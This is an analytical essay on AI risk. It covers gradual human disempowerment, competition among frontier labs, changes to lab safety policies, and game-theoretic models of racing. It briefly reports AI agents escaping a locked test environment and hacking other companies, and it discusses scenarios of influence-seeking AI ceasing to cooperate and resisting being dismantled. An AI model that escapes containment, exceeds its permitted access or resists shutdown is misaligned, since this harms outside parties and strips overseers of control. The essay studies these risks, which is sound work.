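*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a slow catastrophe, "going out with a whimper". Machine learning is better at reaching goals that people can measure, such as fewer reported crimes or more wealth on paper, than at achieving what they actually want, such as fewer crimes or real control over resources. As institutions rely on it more, police forces learn to suppress complaints, and advisers manipulate investors into believing that their money is having an effect. For a while people notice these problems and choose better measures. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for unaided human reasoning, so people hand the job of correcting it to AI as well. Christiano also describes a more sudden ending, in which AI systems that seek influence stop cooperating during a crisis.

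Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, puts more weight on competition between companies. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021), companies adopt software that automates management because companies without it fall behind. The most automated companies trade mainly with one another and come to form a "production web" that can run without people. Eventually it uses up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need. Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that keep up with the change, with the same ending each time. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to play out regardless of who carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant, where if something distracts one person, the others keep going and the straggler catches up.

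Critch counts Zwetsloot and Dafoe's work as an earlier example of such thinking, but says they pay little attention to the feedback that keeps a process on course. In his story that feedback is competition, which shrinks any company that doesn't hand work over to AI. He wrote all the versions of the story himself, so their similar endings illustrate his idea but don't show that the real economy behaves this way.

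*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the fullest account of the mechanism, which begins with competition. A firm that insists on close human oversight may lose to one that lets AI make faster decisions about investments and suppliers, and governments face similar pressure from rival states.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model one part of this competition. In their illustrative figures, a task costs 100 dollars when a person does it and 30 when AI does it, so automating it saves 70. The displaced worker replaces 30 per cent of the lost income and would have spent half of the rest on the industry's products, so the industry loses 35 dollars in sales. With ten equal firms, the firm that automates bears only 3.50 of this loss, and its rivals bear the other 31.50. The firm therefore gains 66.50 dollars, while the industry as a whole gains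 35. Since each further task is harder to automate, firms in the model automate 1.9 times as many tasks as would maximize their joint profits. Every firm can foresee this, but any firm that holds back alone earns less. The model concerns lost sales and does not show that firms also lose control.

Next, people's work stops being necessary. Kulveit and colleagues note that pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent of US output for over a century. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the more complex ones. A calculator does arithmetic, for example, but someone has to decide which sum to do. AI may take over that judgement too. The expectation alone could speed up the change, because students and employers have less reason to invest in skills they think AI will soon replace.

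*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses a bargaining model to show how people's share of resources depends on how much an AI needs them. Suppose an AI that cares only about its own goals could produce 95 per cent as much without people as with them. It would then give up at most 5 per cent of all resources to keep their help. If AI had made resources ten times as productive in human hands, people would need 10 per cent to live as well as they did before AI, so even 5 per cent would leave them worse off. They could get more if they could inflict large losses on the AI, or if it cared about them. Mohseni assumes rather than proves that AI will need people less as it improves.

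Institutions then lose a reason to serve people. States have depended on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials, and Kulveit and colleagues credit this dependence with much of the growth of public education and political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse an order. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies and keeps order with machines would depend on its citizens much less. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to rentier states, which live on revenue from sources such as oil and tend to be less accountable to the people they govern.

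*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) overstates the comparison when it says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia spends heavily on its citizens but gives them little say in government. It illustrates the argument better, because it shows that people can be comfortable without having power. Norway is a counterexample. It was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, although it still depends on its citizens' work.

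Kulveit and colleagues expect problems in the economy, culture and government to make one another worse. Companies can spend their profits on lobbying for fewer limits on AI. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, they come to depend on it while losing power over it. In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous but no longer decide where society is going. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them.

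Christiano explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) why handing work over to AI might be hard to undo. Once people have delegated work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, they have no other way to get the work done, and the system could stop them from dismantling it.

### How much people have delegated

By early 2026, some employers had started replacing people on a large scale. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, and that its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary. Salesforce replaced 4,000 customer-support workers with AI agents. Technology companies laid off more than 100,000 people in 2025 and cited AI as a main reason in over half the cases. These explanations come from employers, who may prefer to credit AI rather than admit they hired too many people.

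Usage data suggest a slower change. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the AI model Claude, found that in 49 per cent of occupations, users had done at least a quarter of the tasks with Claude's help. That share barely changed between November 2025 and February 2026. A task counts even if most workers still do it themselves, so the figure doesn't mean that Claude did a quarter of the work in those occupations. Anthropic also found that collaborative use, in which the model complements a person's abilities, rose slightly over the same period.

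Many users think they could hand over much more. In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, roughly half said AI could already handle at least 50 per cent of their work tasks (Enterprise DNA, 2026, summarizing Anthropic's June report). However, Claude users are probably more enthusiastic about AI than other workers, and they may not hand over every task they think it could do.

None of these figures measures control. An accountant who uses AI for half her tasks may still make every important decision, while a bank that automates only its lending decisions may have given up a great deal of control. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI systems' share of major corporate decisions, their unsupervised spending and their share of economic output. The evidence shows that people are delegating plenty of work, but we can't tell how much influence they have lost until someone collects such data.

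### Why people might keep control

Tom Davidson objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people will still own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, the income from their work goes to the human owners of companies and computers. If they do earn wages, governments can tax them. Most people might lose influence, but a small group of owners, executives and officials would gain it. Davidson also asks why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would compete until they lost power, when truthful AI advisers could warn them. He guesses that if developers solve alignment, so that AI reliably does what people intend, a future in which everyone loses power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

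David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, answered the point about ownership with two historical examples in an interview with Robert Wiblin. England's aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, but they mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Kings once had absolute power but ended up as figureheads. These examples show that ownership doesn't guarantee power when an economy is changing fast. But the aristocrats and kings lost out to other people, so the examples fit Davidson's prediction at least as well as Duvenaud's.

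Davidson's argument about truthful advisers is weaker, and he describes how it could fail. Even with truthful AI available, most customers might prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks, and they might dismiss warnings from users of more honest systems as attacks on their way of life.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat society as passive. Yet English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win limits on AI. Laws and welfare systems also differ between the European Union, China and the United States, so the same technology could affect them differently. Jedlička admits that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* would add that AI surveillance could make future protests less effective.

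*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, points out that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. Christiano argues that states which restrict AI will quickly fall behind in wealth and military strength. The force of this objection depends on how much slower they grow. Suppose two economies start out equal, and one grows more slowly because it keeps people in charge. If it grows by 9 per cent a year and its rival by 10, it still produces 45 per cent of their combined output after 20 years. If it grows by 20 per cent and its rival by 30, its share falls to 17 per cent. Governments could probably accept the smaller loss, but would find the larger one very hard to accept. Nobody has good evidence yet about which case is closer to the truth.

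Delegation might also be good for people. Davidson argues that well-aligned AI could be less selfish and more competent than human leaders, so refusing to hand over decisions could be a grave mistake. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly suggests that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. That seems possible, but people would still need a way to find out that they had trusted the wrong system and to replace it.

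### How well Type-2b fits

Most of those who delegate work to AI are individually insignificant, as Type-2b requires. If one accounting firm or town council refused to use AI, the overall danger would stay the same. The companies that supply the systems and the governments that could restrict them matter more individually. Davidson is hopeful about coordination because there are so few of these actors.

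Handing a task to AI is harder to describe as slightly damaging than burning a litre of petrol. The petrol adds carbon dioxide to the air whoever burns it, but a firm that lets AI do its bookkeeping may harm nobody, and it can change its mind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the means to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority. It defines the danger as existential only if people permanently lose those means. The damage may therefore be close to zero for a long time and then very large, much like Bostrom's two-phase warming.

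In relative disempowerment, nobody need die and world output may soar, so neither of Bostrom's two benchmarks for devastation is met. But he also mentions an existential version of his hypothesis, which covers extinction and the permanent blighting of humanity's potential, and a permanent loss of influence could well count as the latter. Bostrom presents devastation as the lower threshold, yet relative disempowerment could meet only the higher one, because it destroys possibilities instead of lives or wealth. Absolute disempowerment could meet both thresholds if enough people died.

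Bostrom also requires the outcome to be extremely likely by default. Kulveit and colleagues claim only a substantial risk. They quote Critch's estimate of a 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, but even that is well short of extremely likely. The structural perspective has no such threshold, and *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* lists Christiano's slow catastrophe among the risks with structural causes. For now, gradual loss of control is better described as a structural risk that might become a Type-2b vulnerability.

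### Taxes, common rules and human roles

The structural perspective most directly supports taxes and liability, because they change the incentives of every firm at once. In the ten-firm example, a tax of $31.50 on each automated task would make a firm pay for the sales its rivals lose. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a universal basic income or a tax on capital income would not change the incentive to automate, and that a voluntary agreement would not hold because each firm gains by breaking it.

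Their tax corrects for lost sales, though, and nobody knows how to price lost influence. A tax on every automated task would also discourage harmless delegation. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* proposes taxing tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, and argues that governments should act while they still have a reason to care about their citizens. But a government that came to rely on this revenue would have an interest in more AI use, which could bring about the rentier state that the paper warns of. Liability has a different weakness. In Critch's story, companies supply goods so cheaply that nobody can convince a court that the companies are doing harm.

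Both accounts recommend common rules across states. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would rely on norms with monitoring and penalties, while Bostrom doubts that anything short of strong global governance would be reliable. Another part of Critch's story shows why common rules are needed. Countries with looser rules attract the automated companies, and the stricter countries give in or decline. Military AI may be an easier place to start. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that each country should insist that its adversaries keep human control of their forces. A country has a selfish reason to demand this, since an enemy's fully autonomous weapons may be more dangerous than weapons controlled by enemy officers. It is harder to get the country to accept the same limit and let others check that it complies.

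Bostrom considers changing people's motives and mostly sets the idea aside. It looks even less promising here than in his income example, because a manager who refuses to delegate may lose the whole business, which is a far stronger incentive than 1 or 2 per cent of income. Developers can shape the motives of AI systems more directly, and Critch recommends giving them strong preferences against pushing people aside. But Mohseni's model suggests that if an AI's goals are insatiable, its alignment must approach perfection as it becomes more capable. It also suggests that where AI systems that keep more for themselves spread faster, alignment lasts only if someone reliably penalizes the misaligned ones.

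Kulveit and colleagues propose deliberately preserving human roles, which neither founding text does. They suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems may own, and taxing AI to subsidize human participation. They expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more a limit costs firms, the harder they will try to evade it. Davidson thinks it would be wrong to keep people in jobs that aligned AI would do better.

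Which roles people keep matters because, in Mohseni's model, people have leverage only if they can withhold something the AI needs or make it worse off. A job that a company preserves for show lets them do neither. The authority to shut a system down, replace it or cut off its funding could let them do both, as long as the organization can still function while someone uses that authority. For example, a hospital that lets AI schedule its operations would need staff who could run the schedule without it.

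## The race among frontier AI labs: the record and two explanations

Most of the AI systems that take over people's work come from a few frontier labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Leaders and senior researchers at these companies call the technology dangerous, and some say it may soon be advancing too fast. An explanation of the race has to account for both these warnings and the companies' decision to keep building more capable models.

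### What the labs have said and done

One week in September 2026 shows the pattern. That Thursday, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model with large gains in science, coding and cyber security. That Sunday, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Two days later, OpenAI revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

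Some of Anthropic's staff were just as worried. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, said he was leaving because he did not want to contribute to what he saw as a race with OpenAI to build systems that might be impossible to control. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, publicly agreed about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

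The companies' written safety policies are better evidence of conduct than posts by their staff. Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as explained in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research centre whose founding director was Dafoe. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, attributes the change to a collective action problem. According to the policy, the risk to society depends on every developer, so if one paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace. The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research.

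Anthropic now commits to delay in only two situations, both involving models that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or that roughly double the pace of AI progress. It will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have contained the risk of catastrophe, but it has not yet matched them. Neither commitment covers the situation a race makes most likely, in which rivals are close behind and have weak safeguards. In that case the company says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

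The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says that Anthropic abandoned commitments, including a promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous, and asks how far the company broke its word. Holden Karnofsky argued for the change. He was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments, and he thinks that making such specific ones was a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. They judge the change differently, but neither disputes that it happened.

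OpenAI's policy has a narrower clause of the same kind. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework remained the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks. The clause permits weaker safeguards, but it is not evidence that OpenAI has weakened any.

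The evidence on testing time is more limited. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Competition could explain this, but so could automation, since the updated framework relies partly on automated tests. The reports also don't establish whether the shorter reviews miss more problems, so they don't show that testing got worse.

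Claims about lobbying are still unproven. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accused OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. OpenAI told Axios that it was preparing safeguards that governments did not yet require, such as a formal policy for reporting serious incidents. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, admitted that the company did not have such a policy yet.

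One leading lab, OpenAI, has also shown some restraint by pausing part of its work alone, at least briefly. In July 2026 it disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The later Axios article describes the pause as covering parts of frontier development. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra by September.

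Executives nevertheless say that one company can't do much by stopping. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no single company could slow down unless regulators were involved. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a petition along similar lines.

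These people know the industry well, but a company that profits from going fast has an obvious reason to believe that slowing down would be pointless. Their claim is also a forecast. Anthropic fears a situation in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones go on. It changed its policy because it thought this likely, but it writes that the situation "has not yet arisen".

### A bomb test with a 1 per cent risk

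Bostrom's closest parallel to this race is "Castle Bravissimo", his Type-2a case in which the leaders of the Manhattan Project know of a 1 per cent chance that their atomic bomb will ignite the atmosphere. He presumes they would have wanted humanity to wait for the ten years of study needed to settle the question. But they would also have feared that Hitler might go ahead despite the risk, and they might have tested the bomb to make a Nazi monopoly on it less likely.

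If only the United States had waited, little of the danger would have been removed. Had the Americans thought Germany 90 per cent likely to test a bomb anyway, holding off would have cut the chance of igniting the atmosphere only from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent. The test was also a global risk externality, because about 94 per cent of the people at risk lived outside the United States and had no say.

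People can exaggerate the danger from a rival, and work they begin out of fear can continue after the rival is gone. Bostrom mentions an account by Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, suggesting that the physicist Werner Heisenberg discussed the possibility of a runaway chain reaction with Hitler. That possibility may have made Hitler less enthusiastic about the bomb, so Germany may have been more cautious than the Americans could have known. Many Manhattan Project scientists justified their work by the danger of a German bomb but continued after Germany's defeat.

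In footnote 29, Bostrom writes that a race to develop superintelligence could produce a real-world version of this Type-2a vulnerability. In unfavourable circumstances, the leading developer might have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing the lead to someone willing to take greater risks. Anthropic's policy now describes nearly the same choice. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, also compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

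Unlike Bostrom's scientists, the labs don't know how large the risk is or how long it would take to resolve. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, and nobody can promise that ten years of research would make superintelligence safe. This uncertainty makes it harder for a lab to justify going ahead, but also harder for anyone to say how long it should wait.

The example also doesn't meet the definition of a vulnerable world, in which devastation is extremely likely by default. A 1 per cent chance is far below that, though repeating the gamble could close the gap. If every new generation of AI carried an independent 1 per cent chance of disaster, the cumulative chance would pass 50 per cent after 69 generations, or after seven if each carried a 10 per cent chance. But the risks probably aren't independent, since developers may learn from each model that does no harm, or may grow overconfident.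 Even Hubinger's estimate, which covers a whole decade, is consistent with humanity probably surviving. The race therefore has the incentives of a Type-2a vulnerability, but it has not been shown to make devastation extremely likely.

### A few labs or a great many backers

Footnote 29 puts the race in Type-2a because a few powerful developers make the dangerous choices. One could argue instead for Type-2b, since the labs depend on many investors, engineers and customers who each contribute a little. Axios reports that roughly 40 per cent of the stock market depends on expectations about AI, and that about a third of US wealth is in those shares. A saver whose pension fund owns some of them, or a customer who cancels a subscription, has hardly any influence over the race.

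It is harder to say whether individual engineers make a significant difference to the race. Most are probably replaceable, so Coxon's departure is unlikely to slow Anthropic much. But *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites a report that Meta hired one engineer away from Apple with a pay package worth more than $200 million. Meta must have considered that engineer significant.

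Type-2a still fits better, because the money and labour of all these people pass through a few companies. In Bostrom's climate example, each litre of petrol does damage without anyone else having to decide anything. A chatbot subscription adds nothing to the risk of superintelligence until a lab decides to spend the money on a more powerful model. If the leading labs all decided to wait, their customers could not build the model themselves. The Type-2b reading mostly explains why a lab would find it hard to wait. A lab that slowed down would disappoint its shareholders and lose customers, and its best engineers might leave.

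Governments also complicate the classification. A Type-2a vulnerability depends on the semi-anarchic default condition, but OpenAI and Anthropic are both American companies, and the United States could already regulate them. Their rivalry alone doesn't require stronger global governance, just as Uber's rivalry with Waymo didn't.

The American government has largely resisted binding rules on AI, citing the international race as a reason. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026. He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, nothing else would matter. The race between companies thus continues partly because of a race between states, and the race between states fits Bostrom's account most closely. But Bessent could also be citing China to avoid regulation he would oppose anyway. The Type-2a diagnosis depends on whether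 the United States would restrain its labs if it trusted China to do the same.

### What the labs gain and what they fear

Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether a technology makes competition look winner-take-all. AI may, because it can speed up AI research. Suppose a lab is six months ahead and doubles its pace while its rivals continue as before. A year later it will be 18 months ahead, measured at the old pace, and its rivals may never catch up. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's code, and warned that AI might be approaching the ability to build its successors without meaningful human oversight.

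Leads have been short so far, as the gap of a few months between closed and open-weight models on cyber tasks suggests, and no lab has gained lasting dominance by coming first. But a lab will keep racing if it fears that the next lead will be permanent, and it cannot easily test that fear before it is too late to act.

Safety and performance don't always conflict. Customers want models that follow instructions and don't leak their data, so competition rewards that kind of safety. OpenAI's runaway agents also wasted some of the company's training time. Felstead accepts that there may be some profit motive for safe AI if customers demand it or labs fear costly regulation, but thinks competition may distort the calculation. The distortion is probably greatest when safety benefits people who are neither customers nor shareholders. For example, a lab that spends an extra month testing for a rare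 catastrophe loses a month of sales, while most of the people it protects have no connection to the lab.

That explains neglect of an ordinary externality better than a gamble with extinction, because extinction would kill the executives too. A selfish person who believed a project had a 10 per cent chance of killing them would usually stay out of it. But they might join if they thought rivals would create nearly the same danger anyway, because joining would then add little to their own risk of death and could bring them money, influence or a chance to make the technology safer. This reasoning doesn't require malice or even much greed. Anthropic justifies staying at the frontier by arguing that careful developers would otherwise lose their influence.

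Zwetsloot and Dafoe also ask whether technology creates more uncertainty or misunderstanding. Labs can test each other's released products but not the models they keep to themselves. OpenAI announced a stronger model only days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, which shows how much a rival might not know. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which of the situations in its policy applies. If it can't tell whether it is ahead, it can't reliably keep its promise to slow down when it is. A lab that is a year ahead may hurry because it assumes its rivals are hiding something.

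### How competition selects technologies

Dafoe's earlier academic work gives a more general reason to expect labs to develop whatever gives them an advantage. He studied technological determinism, a family of views that technology shapes society and develops in ways people don't fully control. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he discussed the old objection that technology only opens a door, and replied that military and economic competition "forces us through". Groups can ignore a new technology at first, but if one group gains an advantage by adopting it, the others eventually have to do the same or lose resources to that group.

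Dafoe's main example is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about 250 years, the government gathered gunsmiths and paid them not to make guns. On his account the country lost the technology, though historians dispute how completely Japan gave up guns. In 1853 an American fleet arrived with steamships and demonstrated its cannon, and its commander promised to return with more ships. After about 15 years of upheaval, Japan set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Its people had been free to choose a different way of life only while stronger countries left them alone.

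The case supports Dafoe's claim that competition can end restraint, but it also shows restraint lasting for about two centuries. Robert Wiblin, the interviewer, pointed out that the sea had protected Japan from invasion. The labs have no such protection, and their rivals are perhaps months behind. But few people who want to slow AI need two centuries. If competitive pressure took even ten years to harm a cautious country or company, researchers could do a good deal of safety work in that time.

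Competition can shape behaviour without eliminating any competitor. Aircraft designers test wings in wind tunnels so that they don't have to learn everything from crashes. Dafoe suggests that organizations similarly imagine what competition would do to them and adjust in advance, which he calls vicarious selection. Anthropic's policy change looks like an example, since the company gave up its pause commitment before it had lost ground to any rival by pausing.

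Anticipated competition is hard to tell apart from an ideology or an excuse. Dafoe acknowledges, as a methodological challenge, that one could equally well say an ideology of capitalism or military greatness drives people's behaviour. Part of his response is that what scholars find depends on the scale they study. Those who study technology through conversations and daily decisions tend to find people making choices, while those who study centuries of history find regular patterns. Similarly, someone watching waves in a harbour could explain them by wind and thrown stones and still be wrong to dismiss the Moon's effect on the tide.

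Dafoe also thinks that breakthroughs become likely once computing power is cheap enough for many researchers to try the necessary experiments. If so, a lab that abandons a line of research probably delays the discovery rather than preventing it. Dafoe now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, so he has a personal stake in the view that competition limits what a lab can do. Still, he does not seem to think competition decides everything. He told 80,000 Hours that he joined the company partly because, at pivotal moments in history, much depends on the ideas and character of a few people in the room.

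### Ambition, ideology and whether this is a race at all

Some critics deny that anyone has to race. As Dafoe summarizes their view, the idea that artificial general intelligence is inevitable is an ideology that deprives citizens of the chance to imagine AI differently. These critics suspect that people who say they have no choice often just prefer not to make one. Dafoe replies that people who want to change history should know where they will meet structural resistance, so that they don't waste their effort. Both points can be true, because a lab may face real pressure and still exaggerate it.

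Coxon did not accept pressure as an excuse. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". His criticism fits an explanation based on personal ambition, in which the people who run the labs want to build the most important technology in history themselves. Enormous pay and company valuations strengthen that motive. The Manhattan Project scientists who kept working after Germany's defeat are a reminder that people can become attached to a project for its own sake.

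A lab driven only by fear of its rivals should slow down once it has a comfortable lead, as Anthropic promises to do, whereas a lab driven by ambition should keep going. A lab that races only because of its rivals should also welcome a law that slows them all. If Bores is right about OpenAI's lobbying, that is weak evidence against the claim that competition alone keeps OpenAI from slowing down. It is weak because a company might support binding rules in general but object to a badly designed bill, or to a different bill in every state.

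Anthropic and OpenAI have made public commitments that imply each would hold back if others behaved well. Anthropic promises to match its rivals' safety measures if all of them have strong ones, and to delay until it can. In its charter, which Felstead quotes, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project is safety-conscious, shares OpenAI's values and comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. People often call the situation a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios does, but these commitments imply something different from the strict version, in which each player does better by racing even if it knows that everyone else will stop.

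If they mean it, they are in what game theorists call an assurance game. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium, and each lab races only because it doubts the others. Letting the labs verify what their rivals are doing might be enough to stop the race, whereas in a real prisoner's dilemma someone would have to change the payoffs, for instance by fining labs that raced. Rivals have already cooperated a little. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in a joint pilot in 2025, and six large AI companies share safety information through the Frontier Model Forum.

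But a lab gives up little by making these promises until it has to keep them. OpenAI would itself judge whether another project shared its values, and Anthropic would judge whether its competitors' safeguards were strong enough. Bessent's position is also closer to a prisoner's dilemma than the labs' statements are, because a government that cares only about staying ahead would be tempted to keep racing even if its rival agreed to stop.

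### Five questions for the two explanations

The structural explanation is more informative about why labs race at all. Bostrom says that a leading developer might launch an unsafe AI to avoid losing its lead, but he largely takes the value of the lead for granted. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's questions draw attention to the sources of that value: sales, investors' expectations, a possible permanent advantage and the fear that a worse company or country would take the lead instead. Their questions also draw attention to the decision-makers' careers. Bostrom, Zwetsloot and Dafoe don't say how much of the race is due to ambition that would exist even without rivals.

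Any explanation of why this race is worse for AI than for most technologies has to include facts about AI itself, such as its possible use to speed up its own development, because companies also compete to sell ordinary products like shoes. Bostrom's method of changing one technical fact at a time is useful here. If AI could never improve AI research, a short lead would stay short, and a lab could spend an extra month on testing without falling far behind. If reliable safety tests took an hour, labs could compete as hard as they liked without skipping them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask about similar features of technology, so they differ from Bostrom more in emphasis than in substance.

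Both accounts predict that one lab's restraint does little to reduce the risk, but this is less obvious than the labs suggest. In "Castle Bravissimo" every bomb carries the same hidden risk, so it hardly matters who tests first. AI systems from different labs, however, might fail independently. Suppose four labs each have an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is then 18.5 per cent, and if one lab stops, it falls by almost a quarter, to 14.3 per cent. This doesn't fit Zwetsloot and Dafoe's assumption that the risk would stay basically unchanged.

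Anthropic argues that the lab most likely to stop is the most careful one. Suppose that lab has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and three rivals have 8 per cent each. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 23.7 per cent, and it falls only to 22.1 per cent if the careful lab leaves. If the rivals also lost useful safety research as a result, and their risks rose to 9 per cent each, the overall risk would rise to 24.6 per cent. In this example, the careful lab does more good by staying if its presence lowers each rival's risk by at least about 0.6 of a percentage point. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate what Anthropic would need to establish. It would also have to show that it doesn't increase the danger by making its rivals hurry, which its critics could reasonably doubt.

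The semi-anarchic default condition has hardly changed since 2019, so it can't explain why the race speeds up and slows down. It doesn't explain, for example, why Anthropic adopted a pause commitment in 2023 and gave it up in 2026, or why OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026. The structural perspective suggests some possible reasons. A lab that is far ahead or hopelessly behind gains little from extra effort, while two labs that are almost level may each think another month's work will decide the outcome. A public security failure can also make caution temporarily less harmful to a lab's position than speed. But these explanations are easy to invent afterwards, and nobody has a good measure of how intense the race was at each point.

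Bostrom's account is much more useful for explaining why civilization might be at stake. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's questions can help explain why a company takes risks, but they don't distinguish between risking one pedestrian's life and risking everyone's. Bostrom asks whether the technology gives someone the power to cause devastation, and how likely they are to do so if nothing changes. A 10 per cent chance of human extinction amounts to about 800 million expected deaths, which is enough to justify drastic precautions even though it falls short of "extremely likely". But neither account can establish that the chance is 10 per cent, because that depends on what future AI systems will be able to do and whether their developers can control them.

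## What formal models and experiments show about racing

Labs say they race because their rivals do, and Anthropic's policy implies that it would hold back if its rivals did too. Game theorists have built models that show when such a claim could be true. Whoever builds a model has to state what each lab gains from speed, and anyone can then change one number and see whether the race in the model stops. A model can't establish how dangerous AI is or what executives really want.

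### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented one of the first of these models, six years before Bostrom's article on vulnerable worlds. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. The team with the highest score, skill minus safety, finishes first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

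A team receives 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team receives 1 minus its enmity, *e*. A team with an enmity of 0 values a rival's safe win as much as its own, while a team with an enmity of 1 finds it as bad as a disaster.

Suppose each team's skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, and no team knows any team's skill, including its own. If all *n* teams choose the same safety level *s*, a team that cuts its safety slightly, by ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. With enmity *e*, winning instead of losing is worth *es*. But the cut also makes the AI less safe in the 1 case in *n* where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and loss balance at the equilibrium, *s* = μ/(*ne*), or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. Doubling the number of teams or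 the enmity halves the safety level. Safety is also lower when μ is small, because teams of similar skill can win mainly by taking risks.

*Racing to the Precipice* finds, surprisingly, that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other, because they can then tell when the race is close. In one example, two teams have an enmity of 1 and skills between 0 and 2. If they know nothing, both choose full safety. If each knows only its own skill, each sets its safety at half that skill, and the average risk of disaster is 33 per cent. If both skills are public, the weaker team would give up all its safety to win, so the stronger one can keep only as much safety as its lead allows, and the average risk is 42 per cent. With skills between 0 and 1, the average risks in the three cases are 50, 67 and 67 per cent.

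These teams choose only once, though, so they can't see a rival speed up and then respond. In later models, information is useful because teams can do this.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each develop a technology at a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). The firms can observe each other and change speed at any time. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, both firms face a hazard, the yearly rate at which a disaster occurs if it hasn't happened yet. The hazard may increase with the distance above the threshold. The disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

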